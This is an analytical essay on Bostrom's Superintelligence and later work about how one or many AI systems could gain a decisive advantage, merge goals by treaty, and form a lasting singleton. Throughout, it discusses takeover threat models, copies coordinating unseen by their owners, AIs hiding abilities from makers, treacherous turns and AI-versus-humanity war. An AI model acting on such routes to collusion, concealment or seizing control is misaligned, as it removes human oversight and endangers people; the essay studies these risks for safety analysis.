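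Bostrom thinks the leader would be more willing to use its advantage after a second transition than after the first, because it would have superintelligent advice about its options and less to fear from retaliation. The threat of losing nine-tenths of their population would not deter digital minds much if they could restore themselves from backups. They would still need computers to run on, so an opponent that could destroy power stations and chip factories could deter them somewhat. Bostrom suggests that minds with unlimited lifespans might accept even that loss and rebuild.

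Speed matters a great deal on this route, but only in the second transition. The first could have taken decades, and a slow first takeoff makes it more likely that several powers would compete in the second.

### Copies that share a goal

Large organisations are hard to run because their members have interests of their own. Suppose each manager supervises ten people, so that an organisation with a million workers has six layers below the top. If each layer carries out 90% of what the layer above wanted, the workers at the bottom carry out only 53% of what the top intended. At 99% per layer, they carry out 94%. The percentages are arbitrary, but they show why an organisation with very loyal members could grow much larger before it became unmanageable.

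Bostrom takes his version of this idea from Shulman, who argued in 2010 that competition among emulated minds would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. An employer doesn't have to go on supporting a worker that accepts deletion when its job is finished, and can create many variations of the worker and keep only the most productive.

Biologists explain self-sacrifice among relatives with Hamilton's rule. Natural selection favours helping a relative when:

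r × b > c

Here r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. Honeybee workers with the same two parents have an r of 3/4. Copies have an r of 1, so if minds reproduce by copying, selection favours any sacrifice that benefits the other copies more than it harms the one making it.

A government could staff its army and police with copies of one carefully tested mind, and replace each with a fresh copy after a short period, before its loyalties could drift. Shulman pointed out that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a dictatorship.

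All this requires the ability to give many agents the same final goal. Bostrom notes that it need not be a goal anyone would choose for a safe AI, so this is only part of the problem of controlling a superintelligence. Copying an agent does not guarantee a shared goal, because each copy may want something for itself. Two copies of a mind that wants money for itself would compete for money, while two copies of a mind that wants to preserve a particular forest would be allies.

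Loyalty explains why organisations might grow, but not why only one would eventually remain. Several superorganisms could remain rivals, as great powers do, and their members' loyalty would make each one harder to infiltrate. Uniformity also has drawbacks, because copies of one mind share the same talents and weaknesses. Bostrom suggests that training could turn copies of a gifted original into accountants, engineers and whatever else the group needed, but a trick that fools one copy may still fool all of them.

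### What counts as one system

The same question arises for AI models that many people use. Grace pointed out that copies working for different owners need not act together. *Paths to singleton*, a 2016 essay by Benjamin Ross Hoffman, treats all agents with the same utility function (a rule that scores how desirable each outcome is) as a single agent, assuming they would coordinate well enough.

These two views are compatible if what makes a group of systems one agent is their goals, not their code:

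| Case | Same program? | Same goals? | One strategic agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a model that obey rival companies | Yes | No | No |
| Copies that each want resources for themselves | Yes | No, they compete | No |
| Copies that secretly share an aim of their own | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they can coordinate |
| Different systems that have merged their goals | No | Yes | Yes |

Counting owners can therefore be misleading. If fifty companies use copies of one model, and training has given that model a harmful aim, competition between the companies offers little protection. Five models that different developers trained independently are less likely to share the same fault, although distillation may make them less independent than they look.

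Copies with a common aim would still have to recognise one another, communicate without their owners noticing and agree on who does what. They would also have different information, so they could harm each other by mistake, as units of the same army sometimes do. But a copy has an unusually good way of predicting what the others will do, because it can work out what it would do in their place.

### Unification by treaty

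AI powers would have a lot to gain from an agreement. They could avoid wars, develop more advanced AI at a careful pace and divide up space without fighting over it. Suppose one power would have a 70% chance of winning a war that destroyed 20% of everything, with the winner taking the rest. On average, it would end up with 56% of the original total and its opponent with 24%. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger power between 56% and 76% is therefore better for both than war.

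The same is true of countries, yet they fight wars and fail to disarm, partly because each side fears the other will cheat. A reader of Grace's guide gave the example of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The reader said the Soviet Union refused because non-communist countries could outvote it at the United Nations. AI might be even harder to inspect than nuclear technology, since digital minds could design a weapon without leaving much physical evidence.

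Reliable lie detectors would help, but Bostrom describes a way around them. A leader could order subordinates to break the treaty and keep it secret, even from the leader, and then erase his or her own memory of giving the order. A state could prevent this by testing its officials continuously, but only if the tests began before anyone could set up such a scheme.

AI systems might also solve this problem by merging their goals. In an example from *Paths to singleton*, a weaker AI holds 30% of the pair's combined resources. It surrenders to the stronger one, which modifies itself to devote up to 30% of those resources to the weaker one's aims. If the change is permanent, the two no longer have a reason to cheat each other. But the weaker AI needs proof of the change before it gives up its defences. Nobody can reliably read a present-day neural network's goals from the numbers that make it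 up, so the deal would need either much better inspection methods or systems designed to be inspected.

A treaty may also need an enforcer, and any agency strong enough to overrule all the signatories is a singleton. Bostrom thinks superintelligent founders would be much better than people at designing an enforcer they could trust. In reply to a comment on the essay, Hoffman imagines a system that can take over any of the AIs that created it but only enforces their agreement. The commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, would also count a world as a "cooperative singleton" if its members cooperate so well that they act as one. Hoffman agrees that the line between such a world and a multipolar one is blurry.

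Finally, the parties have to agree on how to divide the gains. An AI that could make irrevocable commitments, and prove it had made them, might commit to rejecting any deal that gave it less than 99% of the benefit. The others would have to choose between 1% and nothing. They could protect themselves by committing in advance to refuse unfair offers, so whoever commits first has the advantage. If two AIs made incompatible commitments, there would be no deal and possibly a war. One side could win and form a singleton, or the war could go on indefinitely.

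Bostrom still thinks a treaty might produce a singleton almost immediately after the first transition, because he sees no clear reason why bargaining would take long if it was going to succeed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more cautious about the timing. It lists power-sharing agreements among the solutions that people may need to work on before superintelligence arrives.

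Mistrust could prevent an agreement. According to *Paths to singleton*, a project that believes it can win everything may force the others to race, even if they think it is mistaken. Secrecy makes this worse, since each project also has to worry about rivals it has never heard of. But if the others could identify a leader early enough, they might join forces against it, which would keep the world multipolar.

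### Shared values and self-enforcing codes

A singleton could also form without a conqueror or a treaty. Bostrom's examples include shared values and a self-enforcing moral code. Values would converge only if something led different minds to the same conclusions, such as moral truths that any intelligent being would discover and act on. Bostrom's later work gives little reason to expect this, because he argues that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. The AIs would also have to want the same outcome. If each valued its own survival above all else, they could still go to war despite having similar values.

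A self-enforcing code requires less agreement, because outsiders join to get its followers' preferential treatment. Suppose a fraction p of all agents follow the code. Following it costs an agent c, and it gains b from each follower it deals with. An outsider who pretends to follow the code gets the same benefit unless it is caught, which happens with probability d. Joining pays if:

p × d × b > c

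If c is 1, b is 5 and followers detect 80% of impostors, joining leaves an agent better off once more than a quarter of all agents follow the code, and the code could then spread to everyone. If followers detect only 10% of impostors, joining leaves an agent worse off even when everyone else has joined. This fits Bostrom's conditions that enough agents must accept the code and that monitoring must be feasible. He expects better surveillance and lie detection to make singletons easier to form, and cryptography to make some kinds harder.

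The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed something similar in a 2007 talk, which a reader quotes under Grace's guide. To protect against malicious systems, humans and many AIs would live under a constitution that they all wanted to uphold. The AIs would monitor one another because people would be too slow to do it. If the constitution were strict enough to coordinate the whole world, Bostrom would call the result a singleton, even though no single machine was in charge.

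Bostrom also sees a long historical trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations. He adds that disasters can speed it up, as the two world wars did by leading to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But the trend is weaker evidence for a single ruling machine than for some kind of world authority. A modern state is much larger than a tribe but still leaves most everyday decisions to its citizens.

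### When many systems take control

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways in which people could lose control to many AI systems without any one system taking over. In the first, companies and governments train AI systems to improve things they can measure, such as reported crime, people's stated satisfaction with life or their wealth on paper. The systems become very good at improving these figures, but the figures gradually stop reflecting what people want. People may survive, but they lose influence over the future gradually rather than at a particular moment.

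In Christiano's second story, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence because it helps them achieve some unrelated goal, such as not being shut down. They obey while they are weak, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes some of them to fail, and the failures spread from one automated system to the next. Afterwards, people can no longer get rid of the systems that remain. This could happen without an intelligence explosion or a leader among the AIs. AIs with similar goals could combine their strength and take control earlier, when each was less capable.

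In the "race" ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, a single AI ends up in control. The leading American AI and its Chinese counterpart both have aims that their makers did not intend. They arrange a peace treaty between the two countries. Its main provision is to replace both AIs with a successor they design together, called Consensus-1. People believe that Consensus-1 will serve both nations, but it serves the two AIs that designed it. In 2030 it kills most of humanity with biological weapons.

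This merger is Bostrom's unification by treaty, but with people left out of the real bargain. Each AI has to be sure that the successor will protect its interests, which looks like the hardest step today. AI development in the scenario is very rapid, but the merger doesn't depend on that. Two systems that had been rivals for twenty years could make the same deal, and would have had longer to work out how to trust each other.

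"Flash economy", a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, starts with similar incentives but ends differently. Several AI systems become superintelligent within months, and each comes to run a large part of an industry. To avoid fighting, they divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. People enjoy a year of free housing and luxuries before they discover that they can no longer stop the machines, which eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. No one rules all the sectors, so no singleton forms unless the systems also create an agency to police the borders. An agreement can therefore lead to one ruler or many, depending on how the parties enforce it, and the result is equally bad for people in both stories.

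### Seven scenarios and a survey

In 2021, Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven well-known takeover scenarios by asking whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many, and how the systems acquire harmful goals. A system may pursue a badly chosen objective that its developers trained it on, or it may learn some other goal by accident. Clarke and Martin use "brain in a box" for the familiar scenario in which one AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and seizes the world.

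| Scenario | Progress | Who takes over | Source of the harmful goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden jump | One system | Either |
| Flash economy | Sudden jump | Many | Badly chosen objective |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Badly chosen objective |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Badly chosen objective |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | Badly chosen objective |
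| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Accidentally learned goal |
| Soft takeoff, then decisive advantage | Gradual | One system | Either |

The fourth scenario is also Christiano's. People train AI systems to make the world look good to human judges, and it eventually becomes easier for the systems to control the cameras and other sensors than to improve the world. Production Web is a slower version of Critch's Flash economy. A "sudden jump" here means a break with past trends, which isn't quite the same as Bostrom's fast takeoff. Flash economy, for example, takes several months, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff.

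Many systems take over in five of the seven scenarios. Kokotajlo's soft takeoff is the only one with gradual progress and a single winner. The race ending of *AI 2027* has no obvious place in the comparison, because two systems take over and then turn themselves into one. The comparison would need another variable to show whether the number of contenders changes over time.

In their post, Clarke and Martin also discuss how stable a world of many systems would be. Economic reasoning suggests that nobody could overpower the rest without first gaining a large share of the world's resources, but history suggests that someone can start with almost nothing. Hitler controlled a negligible share of those resources in 1920 and much of Europe twenty years later. The example also supports the opposite view, since an alliance of other powers then defeated him.

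Around the same time, Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance. They invited 135 people and received 75 replies. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each type of scenario was to have been responsible. On average, they gave 16% to a takeover by a single superintelligence, 18% to the first part of *What failure looks like* and 16% to the second. War and misuse together received 26%, and other scenarios 25%. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

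Christiano's two stories together received about twice as much weight as the single-superintelligence scenario, although some of the "other" answers were variations on these three. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It came before ChatGPT, it covered only people who already worked on these risks, and it had no question about whether any of the scenarios might end with the AIs merging.

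*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) classifies experts' published statements instead of polling them. Some experts expect whoever first builds a controllable superintelligence to dominate the world. Others expect humanity to lose control of it, and a third group expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the existing order. The paper puts a sudden takeover by one machine and a gradual surrender to many machines in the same category, so it does not update the 2021 figures. The probabilities of catastrophe it lists, from 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to over 95% for Yudkowsky, do not distinguish between these two outcomes either.

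## Whether a dominant system would take control and keep it

A system could gain a decisive strategic advantage by any of these routes and still leave the world's governments in place. At the end of chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a power with such an advantage would use it to form a singleton. He thinks a superintelligence would be more likely to do so than a human organisation, because it need not share most of the constraints that hold people back.

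### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom's example of human restraint is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials often compare superintelligence with the early nuclear age, including this short monopoly.

Bostrom describes two ways the United States might have turned its nuclear monopoly into a singleton. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. Or it could have offered to give up its monopoly in return for a stronger United Nations, with no vetoes and sole control of nuclear weapons. The failed Baruch Plan was a version of this offer.

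The American atomic advantage was probably not decisive. In early 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled, and bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet air defences. A committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon made the first systematic estimate of what an atomic attack would achieve, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (1949). According to the *Harmon Report*, the first attacks, on 70 cities, could kill up to 2.7 million people and badly damage the oil industry, but the industrial losses would not be permanent and the attacks alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender. The country had won the Second World War despite losing roughly ten times as many people.

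The committee finished in May 1949, three months before the first Soviet test, so American planners still did not expect a quick victory near the end of the US nuclear monopoly. A longer build-up might have changed that, and stopping other countries from building a bomb takes less force than conquering them. But the United States would have had to know which sites to attack, and the Soviet test surprised its intelligence agencies.

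If the United States could not have conquered the world, its failure to try is weak evidence that powers with a decisive advantage hold back. Other motives may have mattered. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, says that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and did not want to start another war.

### Why people hold back

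Bostrom lists several things that can stop a human group from using an overwhelming advantage. Only some of them depend on the goals of the group or the AI.

| What restrains people | Why a superintelligence might differ | Does this depend on the AI's goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns from more land or wealth | It may value each extra unit as much as the last | Yes |
| Aversion to risk, and moral limits | It may choose whatever has the best expected result | Yes, and on how it makes decisions |
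| Uncertainty about what would follow | It may predict the results better | Mostly no |
| Divided leadership | A single agent has no fellow conspirators | Only if it consists of many copies, which must share goals |
| The cost of conquest | Better technology makes conquest cheaper | Partly, since it may not count human deaths as a cost |

Few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and no sensible state would risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. On average, the gambler would break even on both bets. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would have no preference between taking and refusing them, and would accept if the odds were slightly better.

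Suppose an AI securely controls 10% of the world's resources and could try to seize the rest, but would lose everything if it failed. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it tries whenever its chance of success is above 10%. If the value rises only with the square root of the amount, the chance must be above about 32%. If it wants only 5% of the world's resources, it has no reason to try.

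Modest goals are less reassuring than this suggests, because the example assumes the AI's share is secure. An AI that wanted only a few resources might still disarm everyone who could take them away. Bostrom argues later in the book that a machine told to make a million paperclips might never stop, since it could always use more resources to check that it had counted correctly.

When leadership is divided, people who seize power also risk being excluded by their allies later. Suppose that sixty members of a group of a hundred could seize power and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Anyone might end up among the losers, so all hundred have a reason to uphold the existing rules. A single AI does not face this risk, because it would not share power with allies who could exclude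 it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that a company, a project leader or a few security officials who controlled an obedient superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their own country. They would need far fewer willing soldiers and civil servants to carry out a coup.

The United States held back because using its nuclear advantage meant killing millions of people. Bostrom imagines a country so advanced that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to give up their weapons. A first strike would then be much more tempting, and if it aimed to create a fair world government, he is not sure there would be a good moral objection.

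All this shows only that an AI could lack human restraints. Current models learn from human writing, and their developers try to train firm limits into them, but nobody knows whether such limits would survive in a superintelligence. The reasons that do not depend on the AI's goals are more robust, because better forecasts and cheaper weapons would make conquest easier for almost any power that wanted it.

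### Why there is usually a deal

Goldstein gives the opposing case in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. An AI and humanity would have the same reason to avoid a costly war as two rival AI powers. In the bargaining model, which Goldstein takes from Fearon, they compete for a fixed stock of resources. The AI would win a war with probability p. The war would destroy a share d of the resources, and the winner would take the rest. War is then worth:

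AI: p × (1 − d)

Humanity: (1 − p) × (1 − d)

These add up to 1 − d, so the range of deals that both sides prefer to war has width d, the share that war would destroy.

The argument is less comforting when one side is much stronger. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of what is at stake, it can expect to get 98% by fighting. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but those deals leave humanity with only between 1% and 2%. Goldstein limits the model to AI with roughly human-level power, because a far more powerful AI would have no more need to negotiate with humans than a person has to negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill.

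The model applies mainly to the period before an AI has a decisive advantage. After that, the AI loses almost nothing by fighting, and whether people keep anything depends on the AI's goals.

### When bargaining fails

If an AI and humanity disagree about who would win a war, there may be no deal that both would accept. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 60%, humanity puts its own at 80%, and war would destroy 20% of the resources, then the AI would demand at least 48% of the resources and humanity at least 64%, for a total of 112%.

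The two sides could not settle this simply by comparing evidence. Each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Test scores do not show how likely either side is to win. Goldstein also expects many people to see no need to bargain, because they will assume that an AI will always be docile.

Even perfect information may not prevent war if power is shifting. Suppose humanity would have a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year. War permanently destroys 20% of resources, and the winner controls the rest in both years. If each year's resources count as 1, attacking now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humanity.

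If humanity waits, the AI can expect 0.72 from a war next year and will accept nothing less, which leaves humanity at most 0.28. Even if the AI gives up everything this year, peace is worth only 1.28 to humanity, while attacking now is worth 1.44, so humanity attacks. Both sides would prefer a deal that let humanity keep 90% in both years, which would be worth 1.8 to humanity and 0.2 to the AI, instead of the 0.16 the AI expects if humanity attacks now. But by next year the AI would be strong enough to break the deal.

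Fear of a rival's growing power has started real conflicts. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building nuclear weapons. According to Goldstein, Fearon found that rational opponents may be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually, but that sudden shifts are more dangerous. A hard takeoff would be an extremely sudden shift, so it could provoke an attack if the other side knew it was coming.

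Some deals between people and an AI would shift bargaining power, even if each side conceded only part of what the other wanted. The AI would be weaker in every later negotiation if people persuaded it to accept an off switch, and stronger if they let it improve itself even a little.

Fighting between humans and an AI may also be hard to limit once it starts. Countries at war sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. An AI has no civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities, so neither side has an obvious point at which to stop.

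### Sabotage and the race between states

Other governments may intervene before a project produces a dominant system. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to achieve dominance. States could secretly corrupt its training or physically damage its data centres. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the threat of sabotage alone could deter states from seeking dominance.

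A rival government has a motive to sabotage an AI project whether or not it expects the project to control its AI, so it could help prevent an AI takeover without believing in one. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an American superintelligence that escaped would be no better from China's point of view than one that obeyed the American government.

Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning to argue that a race between states would be self-defeating. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower a nuclear state, rivals could reasonably see the project as a threat to their existence and attack it before it was finished. They might use a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, hoping the leading state would not respond with nuclear weapons.

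The leader can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know how close the leader is to winning, or believe they can still win themselves. Rivals can keep up if they can steal the leader's work, but security that prevents theft gives them more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, racing against each other is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. If q is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is the better choice when:

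10q > 2q + (1 − q)

This is true for any q above one in nine, so each state needs very little trust in the other. But the result depends heavily on the low value assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, each state would hold back only if it thought the other was at least as likely as not to do the same. If it were more than 10, each would race whatever the other did. A government confident of controlling its superintelligence might well value sole possession that highly.

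Fear can also lead a government to race despite the risks. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds superintelligence.

### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

A country with a large lead in AI would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot force Russia to give up anything it considers vital. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, also of the Carnegie Endowment, discuss whether AI could remove this limit.

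Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after an attack. An attacker could try to prevent retaliation by destroying all of its opponent's weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building defences that stop the missiles. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think AI could help with all of these, but doubt that any country could be confident enough of success to attack.

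Submarines are especially hard to find. Radar barely works under water, the ocean is full of noise, and navies design submarines to be quiet. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to cause false detections. Mobile missile launchers are easier targets because an AI could search satellite images much faster than human analysts, but their owners could respond with netting, decoys and faster vehicles.

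The attacker has to find every weapon. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If an opponent has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only 60%, assuming the attempts succeed or fail independently. The attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each submarine to have a 99% chance of destroying all ten, and it could not rehearse on the real targets.

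These are good reasons for a cautious president not to attack, but they apply less well to an AI acting for itself. It might accept odds that no president would, and it has no population to protect, though it would still need computers and electricity. Its opponents might not know where to aim, or might find that the relevant data centres were in their own cities. If an AI gained power by advising governments, they would have nothing to retaliate against. Nuclear weapons are therefore a stronger obstacle to a country that uses AI to dominate the world than to an AI that takes over from within.

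### How much time rivals have

Rivals can stop a leader only after they notice the danger and before the leader becomes too powerful to stop. If they need two weeks to prepare an attack, a two-day takeoff is over before they can respond, while a two-year takeoff leaves plenty of time. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into an advantage with how quickly other states adapt. A government that adapts slowly can therefore be vulnerable even without a fast takeoff.

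However, some rivals may expect a fast takeoff. They would know that they must act before it begins, when the evidence is weakest, so they might start a war over a project that was going to fail.

Secrecy shortens the warning time at any speed of takeoff. A very large project is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and equipment and employs well-known researchers, but its results may be easier to conceal. For example, if a country covered the ocean floor with sensors, others would notice, but they might not notice that it had become much better at analysing data it already collected. An AI that hid its abilities from its makers would also hide them from any foreign spies among the staff.

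Katzke and Futerman think a gradual rise is unlikely to produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would see it coming and could copy the technology or intervene. This is a serious objection to the slow-lead scenario, but rivals with time to intervene might not use it. Britain did not go to war to stop the American economy from overtaking its own in the nineteenth century. A gradual rise may never include a step alarming enough to justify a war, and countries that come to depend on the leader's AI would harm themselves by attacking it.

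### Could a singleton last forever?

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Human dictatorships often fall when the ruler dies or the army changes sides, but an AI could survive by copying itself and use machines that obey it as its army.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a dominant system could keep its goals unchanged while spreading through space. It would send out probes that build copies of themselves, check each copy's software repeatedly, and use error-correcting codes to prevent mutations. Distant colonies could then pursue the original goals long after losing contact with one another, though the same precautions would also preserve any mistakes in those goals.

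Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects that no agency could prevent every threat to itself, which Bostrom's definition seems to require of a singleton. Perhaps nothing could survive the end of the universe, or a physical disaster that changed the laws of nature. The objection counts against the word "perpetually", but it gives little hope to anyone living under a singleton, since the end of the universe is probably many billions of years away.

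Hidden rivals are a more practical difficulty. One reader of Katja Grace's guide to the chapter pointed out that a small AI could stay unnoticed for thousands of years, or leave at close to the speed of light, and that searching all matter for such systems would be an enormous task. Another replied that a ruler could let other AIs exist as long as it stopped them from becoming too powerful, for instance by controlling the computers they run on. This reply addresses the problem of small rivals on Earth better than that of a rival that has already left.

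Small yearly risks of failure add up, which makes it hard for people to contain an AI indefinitely and would also make it hard for an AI to rule the world indefinitely. With a constant 0.1% chance of collapse each year, a singleton would have about a 63% chance of falling within a thousand years. To last for millions of years, it would have to keep that risk far lower. A superintelligence might manage this, since it could study its own weaknesses for as long as it ruled. Its eventual collapse would not help humanity if it had already killed everyone.
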